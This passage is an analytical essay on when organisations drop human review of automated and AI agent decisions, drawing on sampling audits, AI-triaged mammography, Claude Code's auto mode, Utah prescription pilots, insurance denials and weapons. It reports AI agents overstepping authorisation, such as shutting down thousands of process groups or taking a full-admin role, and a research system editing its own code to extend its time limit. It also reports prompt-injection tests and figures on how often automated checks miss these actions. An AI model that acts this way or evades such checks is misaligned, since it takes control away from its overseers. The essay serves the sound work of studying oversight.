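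Public trust is harder to assess. Landlords steadily automated their lifts despite passengers' fears. McLucas and colleagues also found doubts among professionals: pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two were as safe, while pilots used to two didn't. If trust comes mostly from experience, people will probably come to trust automation after it is introduced, and their doubts are unlikely to delay it for long.

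When the data are weak, a regulator's decision depends largely on whether the burden of proof falls on those who want to remove the operator or on those who want to keep them. The 1981 task force found no measurable difference between two crew sizes and let airlines use the smaller one. EASA couldn't establish that one pilot in the cruise was as safe as two, and kept the larger crew. US railway regulators have moved between these positions while admitting that the statistics were inconclusive.

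The task force could draw on accident counts from millions of flights, because regulators had allowed two-person jets since 1965. Neither EASA nor anyone else has such a record for large airliners with one pilot in the cruise. A regulator would need about 15 million flights without a fatal accident to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in five million flights. It can't gather that evidence without first allowing the flights, although trials on cargo aircraft and in simulators could provide some. A firm that reviews every action an AI agent takes in high-stakes work has a similar problem, because it never observes what would happen without review.

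### How far the history applies to AI agents

These cases are well known largely because the operator disappeared. A fairer test would start with a list of jobs from some past year and follow all of them. The economist James Bessen did roughly this with about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, and found only one that automation had eliminated, the lift operator. The other occupations may still have lost tasks, and a firm can drop a review step without abolishing an occupation. But his finding suggests that a history based on cases like lifts and telephone exchanges greatly overstates how often people disappear from a process.

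Each machine also did one narrow job. A lift can stop in the wrong place or move with its doors open, and engineers could list such failures and build a device to prevent each one. An AI agent that writes software, answers customers and places orders can fail in ways that nobody has listed. By this comparison, people should be slower to leave AI agents unsupervised than they were with lifts.

But many of the old causes of delay are weak or absent for AI agents. A landlord had to rebuild a lift and AT&T had to reorganise its business, but a user can remove an approval step by changing a setting. Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in a single day. Unions defended firemen and flight engineers because review was, or had become, their members' whole job. Approving an agent's commands is usually a small, tedious part of somebody else's job, so few people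 would strike to keep it.

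## Sampling audits, risk tiers and automated checks in place of full approval

A firm that no longer requires human approval for every action can have people review a sample of the actions or only the risky ones, or have a second AI system review them all. These checks cost less than full approval, but they may miss different errors, or find errors only after the damage is done.

### Dodge's sampling plan

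In 1943 the engineer H. F. Dodge published a plan for inspecting goods coming off a production line in a continuous stream. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), from Bell Labs, describes it. The inspector checks every item until *i* in a row are free of defects, then checks only a fraction *f* of them. When a sampled item is defective, the inspector goes back to checking every item until another *i* in a row are free of defects.

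The same plan would work for an AI agent's actions. If a share *p* of them are wrong, a perfect reviewer needs an average of (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁱ) / (*p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ) actions to see *i* clean ones in a row. The sampling that follows lasts 1/(*fp*) actions on average, of which the reviewer checks 1/*p*. Dividing the reviewed actions by all actions gives the share reviewed in the long run:

*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ).

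The table shows the results for a clean run of 50 and a sample of one in ten.

| Error rate | Share of actions reviewed | Unreviewed errors per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1 |
| 1% | 16% | 8 |
| 4% | 46% | 22 |
| 5% | 59% | 20 |
| 10% | 96% | 4 |

Review resumes automatically when quality drops, so no manager has to notice the drop or argue for more reviewers. Unreviewed errors therefore peak at about 22 per 1,000 actions, however bad the agent becomes. Mayureesawan tested the formula in simulations in 2013 and found it very accurate for production runs of 2,000 items or more.

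A firm that knew its agent's error rate would do better to follow Deming and review everything or nothing. Sampling insures against a change in that rate. In the earlier example, a review costs $3, an error costs $500 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. While the agent is 99.9% reliable, the sampling plan costs about 27 cents more per action than no review at all. If a new model version raises the error rate to 5%, the plan saves about $7.80 per action. Sampling therefore saves money overall if the agent has the higher error rate for more than about one action in thirty.

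The plan relies on reviewers noticing errors. If they catch as few as Anthropic's paid testers did, an agent with a 5% error rate appears nearly error-free, and the share reviewed rises only to about 14% instead of 59%. To address this problem, the continuous sampling standard from ASTM, a standards body, has the supplier reinspect a sample of the items that inspectors have already checked to find out how good the inspectors are.

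When reviewers check a random one in ten outputs, an average of nine errors get through before they see one, even if they catch every error they see. This is true at any error rate, because each error has the same one-in-ten chance of being sampled. Nine errors at $500 each cost $4,500, which many firms could accept, but at $500,000 each they cost $4.5 million.

Sampling works better against repeated errors. In Darapaneni and colleagues' hypothetical case, a purchasing agent placed forty overpriced orders before the monthly review. A reviewer who checked a random 10% of the agent's orders as they went out would, on average, reach an overpriced one by the tenth such order, and would have only a 1.5% chance of missing all forty.

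### What a thousand clean audits prove

Suppose an agent takes 50,000 actions in a year, and the firm audits 1,000 of them at random and finds nothing wrong. Each action had a 2% chance of being audited, so if 150 were bad, the chance that the audit missed them all would be about 5% (0.98^150). The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%, but that still allows for nearly 150 bad actions. If its auditors notice only half of the errors in the actions they check, there could be nearly 300.

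Auditing more actions improves on this only slowly. With perfect auditors, a firm would have to audit about 13,000 of the 50,000 actions to rule out ten bad ones with the same confidence, and 47,500 to rule out a single one. Random audits work well for measuring how often an agent makes common mistakes, but they can't show that it never makes a particular disastrous one unless the firm audits nearly everything.

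### Reading the record of an agent's work

An audit that checks only final answers can also miss a faulty method. In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, one test was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent would have passed. The team discovered the shortcut only by examining how the agent had reached the answer.

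An auditor who checked only the results would have counted this task as clean. The agent might use the same shortcut next time on an atypical fly, so the bound from a thousand clean audits covers only errors the auditor could see.

Checking an agent's method takes much longer than checking its answer. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which researchers asked the system which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer paid $60 an hour would take half an hour to read it, at a cost of about $30. Auditing one task in ten this way costs as much as spending $3 to review every task. Asking the agent to summarise its reasoning would be cheaper, but Passi and Singh warn that such summaries are often incomplete or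 wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

Someone who watches the agent while it works can step in before a mistake spreads, but has even less time to make sense of the record. In a task about how flies walk, the laboratory's lead researcher therefore chose one signal to look at, a plot of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't, something has already gone wrong. The plot takes seconds to read, but it can miss errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

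Passi and Singh use the term "steering" for the instructions and limits that a person sets before the agent starts. The laboratory's team debated how much of the scientific method to put in the instructions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones made it use more computing. Detailed instructions also take an expert time to write, and if they spell out the whole method, the expert has already done much of the work.

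Limits do not help if the agent can change them. In 2024, Sakana AI tested a system for automating research. When its experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to extend it by editing the code. This is a reason to enforce limits from outside the agent, as the rule of "least privilege" does.

Passi and Singh's cases show that some errors leave no trace in the finished work, and that even an expert has to know where to look for them. The cases come from a single laboratory and a few published examples, so they can't show how common such errors are.

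### One reader or two

Risk-tiered review gives full review to the cases judged most dangerous and less to the rest. The best test comes from breast cancer screening, where European programmes normally have two radiologists read every scan. Over 99% of screening scans show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend nearly all their reading time on healthy women.

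*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. The researchers randomly assigned half to standard reading by two radiologists. For the other half, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. The radiologists could see the score, and for the riskier scans they could turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas.

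| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the work of reading scans fell by 44%. It couldn't have fallen by much more than half, because every scan still had at least one human reader.

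Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear scan and the next screening, so they are the trial's main measure of what the readers missed. The AI-supported group had 12% fewer, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly met that standard.

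Detection rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. The researchers assigned women at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but, by the reported rates, only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Finding the extra cancers early may still save lives, but the trial hasn't followed the women for long enough to tell.

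The extra detections presumably came from the scores and the marks rather than the sorting, because removing a second reader doesn't by itself find more cancers. The trial tested all three together, so it can't separate their effects. A firm that copied only the sorting, without helping its reviewers spot errors, couldn't expect the same result.

The scores may have helped partly by concentrating cancers in the scans that radiologists examined most closely. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues on the first 80,000 women, found that one in 14 scans with a score of 10 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 160 across the AI-supported group. The researchers intended this effect, expecting radiologists to search harder when they knew that a scan was risky and to raise fewer false alarms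 when they knew it wasn't. In the signal detection model, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 who weighs all mistakes equally would catch about 6% of targets when one in 160 scans contains a target, and 39% when one in 14 does. Radiologists catch far more than that because they care much more about missing a cancer than about a needless recall, but they should still catch a larger share when cancers are more common.

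### When the sorter is wrong

If the AI scores a dangerous case as safe, that case gets less human attention than it would have had without AI. Lång and colleagues' interim figures give some idea of how often this happens. Of the 244 cancers found with AI support, 36 were in scans that the AI had sent to a single reader, and six of those were among the 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7.

A person still read those scans, so the sorter's mistakes could be caught. If nobody had read the scans with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists would have had about two-thirds less of the remaining reading to do, but six cancers would have been missed. At the researchers' assumed speed of 50 scans an hour, radiologists spent about 100 hours on these low-risk scans for each cancer they found. Many hospitals would consider that worthwhile, but a firm would not pay for 100 hours of review to catch one $500 error.

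Six is also a minimum, because the single reader may have missed some cancers too. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined 1,254 known cancers and found that the AI system had given its top score to 93% of those that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40% of the interval cancers. Some interval cancers weren't yet visible at the time of the scan, but the system was still weakest on the cancers that people had also failed to find, where a second opinion would have been most useful. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reported in January 2026 that the Swedish team was still analysing its results by risk score and reviewing which interval cancers the readers had missed.

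The amount of review work removed depends on where the threshold is set. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a UK study, modelled two ways of sending some scans to a single reader. One cut the workload by 44% but missed one cancer that routine reading had found, while a more cautious version cut it by 37% and missed none.

A threshold that works in one place may not work in another. In the Swedish trial, the score was supposed to put about a tenth of scans in each of ten groups, but only 7.2% received a 10, so fewer women had a second reader than the scale implied. This did no apparent harm. When a British team put Google's screening system into live use, the scans differed enough from earlier data that its thresholds needed recalibrating, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer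 screening*. A firm can detect this kind of drift by auditing a random sample of the cases its sorter marks as safe. The Swedish trial also sensibly sent scans to two readers when the software failed to score them, as happened for 342 women.

### Sorting actions by the damage they could do

The Swedish system sorted scans by how likely they were to show cancer. An agent's maker can instead sort actions by how much harm a mistake would do, which is often easier to judge in advance.

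Claude Code's auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers, largely by potential harm. Actions that only read or search files go ahead without a check. Edits inside the project's folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. An AI model checks everything else, including shell commands and anything that reaches outside the project. No person reviews actions in this last tier unless the model keeps blocking the agent, whereas the Swedish trial kept a human reader for every scan.

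The middle tier relies on someone reviewing the edits before they reach customers. Engineers do this on some projects by reviewing the finished change, but the records of agents' pull requests suggest that on many projects nobody does. An edit that was easy to reverse on the programmer's computer may be much harder to reverse once customers depend on it.

### How well automated approval works

Nearly all the evidence on auto mode comes from Anthropic, which sells it. In the tester study, the automated check blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The check's block rate stayed flat throughout a session.

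Adding a person to the check would hardly have helped. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check let through, so the check and the testers together would have stopped 89.6%. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to recognise too, which is similar to the Norwegian finding about interval cancers. A firm therefore can't work out the protection from two layers by multiplying their separate miss rates.

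In an earlier Anthropic test, the check missed 17% of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user had authorised. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It could be higher still, because the test included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so it left out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic says that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for people who approve each action carefully.

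The check stopped 83% of overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Under the signal detection model, those rates imply a sensitivity of about 3.6, compared with roughly 0.8 for the testers. The two sensitivities come from different sets of actions, but that alone doesn't explain so large a gap. The check runs in two stages, and the first alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Over 50,000 ordinary actions, the first stage alone would needlessly block about 4,250, compared with 200 for both stages together, so Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions.

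Anthropic asked outside testers to examine the check. Apollo Research tested it with synthetic dangerous actions, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude in auto mode. But the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09% even without the check, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves. The same tests are more informative about OpenAI's automated reviewer, because the model it guarded was easier to hijack. That reviewer cut the success rate from 19% to 5.8%, and OpenAI has since released a new version.

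Because automated checks cost so little, a firm has a financial reason to keep them well after its agent becomes too reliable for human review to pay for itself. If an automated check costs one cent and stops 83% of $500 errors, it pays for itself until the agent makes fewer than one error in about 41,500 actions. A $3 human review that catches 80% of the same errors stops paying for itself at about one error in 133 actions.

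But a cheap automated check also makes human review uneconomic sooner. An agent that is 98% reliable makes enough errors to justify the $3 reviewer. If an automated check removes 83% of those errors, the agent and its check together are 99.66% reliable, which is above the reviewer's break-even point of 99.25%. The firm can then save money by dropping the reviewer, although the agent has not improved. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that controls exist between approving everything and trusting the AI, but this one delegates the approval to another AI.

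### The flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in real use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

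These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 10,000 sessions ran in each mode, and serious harm occurred in six of each. If the systems flagged 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic didn't publish the numbers needed to rule this out.

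Users also choose their mode. Someone working on a company's live systems may keep manual approval because mistakes there are serious, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Auto mode could also look worse than it is if people use it for long, ambitious jobs in which more can go wrong.

Comparing new users from before and after the default changed in August would be better than comparing people who chose different modes. People who signed up in the weeks before and after the change were probably similar, but most of the later group would have started in auto mode. If the rate of serious harm per session, or per thousand actions, fell among all new users after the change, that would be good evidence for the automated check.

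### Which errors a check can stop in time

Whether a check can prevent harm depends on when it runs and on whether the error is visible at that moment.

| Design | When it runs | What it can stop before harm | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling audit | Usually after the action | Later repeats of the same error | One-off errors |
| Risk-tiered review | Before the action, for the top tier | Errors in cases the sorter rates as risky | Dangerous cases that look routine |
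| Automated check | Before each action it covers | Visibly destructive or unauthorised actions | Harmless-looking steps based on a false assumption |

An audit can still prevent harm if it takes place before the harm occurs. The biologists could have published a result based on one fly, but they examined the log first, so they lost only time. An audit of a payment finds the mistake after the money has gone. Delaying payments by a day would let a firm audit them first, and it could do the same for any action that isn't urgent.

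Combining the designs helps less than the separate figures suggest. Suppose an agent takes 50,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful, and an automated check stops 83% of the harmful ones, so eight or nine get through. Randomly auditing a tenth of all actions would cost $15,000 and find, on average, fewer than one of these. If each error costs $500, the audit costs more than it saves by catching mistakes, though a smaller one might be worth paying for to detect whether the agent or the check has got worse.

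All three designs can miss an error that is rare, looks ordinary and can't be undone, such as a single payment to a fraudster whose invoice resembles a regular supplier's. The automated check may not flag the payment, and the risk sorter may classify it as routine. An audit of one in ten actions has a 90% chance of missing it, and would come too late to stop it anyway. To prevent such a payment, a firm can have a person confirm the account details with the supplier before any money goes to a new account. This adds an approval step, but only for a small share of the agent's actions.

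## Whether review is also dropped for high-stakes and irreversible decisions

Confirming suppliers' account details takes little work because few payments go to new accounts. In medicine, insurance and war, a much larger share of decisions can do serious, irreversible harm. The break-even rule supports two opposing predictions about how long people will keep reviewing AI decisions in these fields.

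One view is that review will persist, because the larger the potential loss, the more reliable a system must be before skipping review makes sense. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this, arguing in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that safety concerns, often backed by regulation, already slow the spread of AI in highly consequential tasks and will continue to do so. Their example is a sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic, which did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

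The second prediction is that human review will decline even for high-stakes and irreversible decisions if waiting for a reviewer is itself harmful, or if a mistake would harm someone other than the organisation that pays for the review.

Laws and contracts often require a person to approve high-stakes or irreversible decisions, but that person may stop checking them carefully. Review is formal if a person has to approve the decision, and effective if that person would notice and stop a bad one reasonably often. An organisation that must keep the approval step but wants to spend less on it can shorten each review until it costs almost nothing, though the reviewer will then catch very few bad decisions. The time spent per case and the share of cases refused give some idea of how effective a review is. Planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches would measure it directly, but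 hardly anyone does this in the fields where these decisions are made.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI chatbot from Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, under a state programme that temporarily waives rules for companies testing AI. The chatbot can't issue new prescriptions, change doses or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

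The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a schedule for reducing human review of prescription renewals. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fortune (2026) reported a stricter version, with 250 renewals reviewed in each category of medication before the AI could act alone, but Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same patient numbers as the agreement.

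Utah has since approved similar plans for other companies. Legion renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce has set pass marks for it. Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams, under conditions described in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Company | Checked before issue | Checked after issue | Later checks | Condition for moving on |
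|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | Consistent safety, no stated pass mark |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample | Over 98% agreement with doctors, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | 10% each month | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events |

ABC News reports that Nolla plans to have two doctors independently approve each of the first prescriptions, while *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) mentions only one. The app's price starts at $4.99 a month, which would buy about two minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour. At that price, the company probably can't afford to have doctors read every case for long.

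The early stages include too few patients to rule out rare, serious mistakes. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and each patient asks for one. Even doctors who spot every dangerous renewal would have a 78% chance of finding none among the first 250 patients, and a 29% chance of finding none among all 1,250. The first 250 patients also average little more than one per drug across 190 drugs.

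The state would need far more evidence under the break-even rule. If a doctor's review costs $10 and catches 80% of the renewals that would do $500,000 of harm, the review pays for itself as long as at least one renewal in 40,000 is that dangerous. To be 95% confident that the AI's rate was lower than that, the state would need about 120,000 reviews without finding a dangerous renewal, nearly a hundred times as many as the contract requires.

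Utah's best answer is that existing human review is weak too. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the contract, says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The chatbot must ask about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent health changes. If the proposal is right, an unreviewed AI could check patients more carefully than a doctor who approves a pharmacy's request between appointments. But the company had an interest in describing current practice that way.

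Delay also harms patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Americans' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year, and he attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. That includes people who can't afford the drugs, and a faster renewal won't help them. Still, for a patient in a rural county with no doctor, waiting for review could be more dangerous than the AI's mistakes.

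### What agreement with doctors measures

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. The agreement rate rises to 97% if it includes every case where either doctor found the renewal appropriate.

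This way of counting can only raise the figure, because the second doctor didn't look at renewals that the first had accepted. The 91% would fall short of both Legion's and Nolla's pass marks, and the 97% would meet only Nolla's, though the pilots may count disagreements differently.

The doctors in Utah question 9% of renewals, so they are doing more than clicking through. By comparison, Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts. The Utah review appears to be effective so far, although the sample is small and the doctors work for Doctronic. Nobody has published how many dangerous renewals the doctors would catch.

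*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that Utah state officials prepared for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging about the AI, but it also suggests that a single doctor's approval is a noisy test. In most of the disputed cases, the second doctor thought the first had been wrong to ask for more information.

Agreement is also a risky condition for reducing review. A doctor who approves everything without reading it agrees with the AI 100% of the time, so inattentive reviewers help a company reach a 99% pass mark sooner. Utah has commissioned an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data, which should help. The state could also add a few unsafe renewals to the queue, as in the planted-error method for training reviewers, and require the doctors to catch most of them before the company reduces review.

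### How far the pilots have got

Review has lasted longer than Doctronic hoped. Its founders thought tens of thousands of patients might use the system in the first year, but seven months after launch the system was still in its first phase, in which a doctor approves every renewal. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

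Doctors have resisted the programme. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only after the fact, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme. The board's chair, Alan Smith, pointed out that the drug list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The state later removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

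The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argues that the programme is already safe because a licensed doctor reviews every decision. That argument will no longer apply once the second phase begins.

About three months in, officials had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. They also had no robust evidence of benefits, and outside testers had found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system could exploit. Because a doctor reviewed every renewal, the lack of reported incidents is little evidence of what the AI would do alone.

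Checking renewals afterwards can still prevent some harm. A patient with a 90-day supply has taken only a pill or two by the next day, so a prompt review leaves time to cancel the rest. Monthly sampling prevents less, because a patient may finish a 30-day supply before anyone looks at the renewal, and at least nine renewals in ten go unchecked.

Even in the last phase, about a third of requests would still reach a doctor if doctors handle the 28% that the AI declines and check 5% to 10% of the rest. That share could fall without a new phase or a new contract. Reviewers judged 31% of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious, and Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If the AI stopped escalating 31% of the declined requests, only about a quarter of all requests would reach a doctor.

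The pilots therefore offer some support for both predictions. Utah has kept full review for months because the stakes are high, but every contract is written on the assumption that full review will end, and officials have about 40 more proposals to consider. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, hasn't authorised any AI chatbot and has indicated it will take a hands-off approach, so the federal regulation that Narayanan and Kapoor cite may be a weaker constraint here than they expected.

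### Diagnosis without a clinician

The FDA has allowed some AI systems to diagnose alone since 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. The system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic damage. In its main trial, with 900 patients at primary care clinics, it detected 87.2% of cases that needed attention and correctly cleared 90.7% of people who didn't have the disease.

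A positive result sends the patient to an eye specialist, so a person still checks the system's false alarms. Nobody checks the patients it clears, though a missed case is the more harmful mistake. The FDA could accept this partly because the disease usually develops slowly and patients should return for another test within about a year. Many people with diabetes also never see an eye specialist, so their realistic alternative is often no examination.

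European regulators have allowed similar systems. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received approval in 2022 to report on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal. It leaves the rest to radiologists. In 2025 the British company Skin Analytics obtained approval for DERM, which can assess suspicious skin lesions without a dermatologist. By contrast, the Swedish mammography trial kept a human reader for every scan.

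These approvals show that regulators will let a system work without a clinician on some narrow tasks where mistakes can be serious. But a hospital with such a system may still have a doctor look at every result, and there is little public data on how many do.

### Insurance denials signed in seconds

American health insurers must usually have a doctor sign a denial made on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna could sign these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to the report, a simple computer program flagged claims for denial when the test or procedure was not on Cigna's list of those it considered appropriate for the diagnosis.

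Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours. Even three minutes per claim would have taken 15,000 hours.

Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests and didn't deny anyone treatment, because it applied after patients had received care. The process could still leave patients with bills they shouldn't have had to pay. According to ProPublica, the company expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

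The software was far simpler than today's AI, and it didn't need to be reliable for review to decline. When an insurer wrongly refuses a $200 claim and the patient doesn't appeal, the insurer saves $200, whereas the break-even rule assumes that an uncaught error costs the firm money. A doctor who catches the mistake costs the insurer both wages and the claim. The insurer therefore had no financial reason to pay for effective review, however reliable the software was, and kept the doctors because it needed their signatures.

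States have since passed laws about AI in these decisions. Under California's law, in force since January 2025, only a licensed clinician competent in the medical issue may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial personally, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

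Insurers can still use software to approve claims under these laws. Treating approvals differently is reasonable because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, so the insurer can be trusted to watch for such mistakes.

Of the three laws, Arizona's comes closest to requiring effective review. A law that only requires a clinician to make the decision might not have stopped Cigna's process, since doctors were formally making those decisions already. But none of the three specifies how long a review should take or how many wrongful denials a reviewer should catch.

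California and Texas regulators can audit insurers' use of these systems, and California's can impose fines. The laws are recent, and there is little public evidence of how regulators enforce them. An auditor could start with the computer logs that record when a doctor opened and signed each case. ProPublica's 1.2-second figure was so damaging because it came from Cigna's own records.

The federal government has created a similar conflict of interest in Medicare, its insurance programme for older people. In January 2026 it began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should cover certain treatments. Only a licensed clinician can refuse coverage, but the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save, so they profit when their clinicians agree with the software that a treatment should be refused. The government says it will monitor these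 decisions, and the rate at which patients win appeals will be an early sign of whether the monitoring works.

### Changes to live computer systems

Anthropic advises Claude Code users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This should be manageable, since only 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's data on business agents appeared irreversible.

Nobody has published how many users follow the advice. To find out, Anthropic would have to identify sessions where the agent could change a live system, then count how often a person read the command before it ran. The figures on permission settings cover all kinds of work, so they can't show whether people are more careful with a company's main database than with a hobby project.

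Anthropic's account of its own practice suggests that even experts don't manually review every important action. Anthropic uses auto mode as the default for all its internal work with Claude Code. In one long session, the agent tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of expensive chips. In another, it was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full administrative control. The agents evidently had enough access to do great damage, and an automated check, rather than a person, stopped them in both cases.

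The company still keeps people involved in some of these decisions. Auto mode never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. To take one of these actions, a user has to switch to another mode or run the command personally. This keeps human approval where the loss would be largest, and the extra steps make it hard to approve by reflex.

Manual approval didn't reliably prevent serious damage. Of the flagged manual-approval sessions, 6.3% included serious harm the user hadn't requested. In those sessions, either a person approved the harmful command or a rule written earlier allowed it. An audit that checked only whether the team used manual approval would have missed these failures.

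### Weapons and the time to decide

Air defence is the clearest case in which review causes too much delay. A missile that appears over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in about 83 seconds. For more than 40 years, navies have had guns that can detect and fire at such missiles automatically. A sailor can watch the system and switch it off, but approving each shot could take too long.

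US policy allows autonomous weapons to attack targets without a person approving each one. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that the systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons need a special review by senior officials before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. Officials can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

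That review covers the weapon's design and intended use, so it happens long before any particular attack. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch the system on. Whether this counts as effective control depends on how predictable the weapon is and how quickly conditions change after launch.

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted contracts that permitted any lawful use, and it labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute illustrates the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since a customer can turn to a supplier with fewer conditions.

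Analysts choosing targets for later attacks usually have more time than a ship's crew, but the best-known reports suggest they don't always use it. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. They believed the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

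If that account is accurate, a person approved each target but could have caught few of the errors, because most men the system wrongly marked would pass the check. The Israeli military disputed the report, denied using AI to identify militants, and said that analysts examine each target independently.

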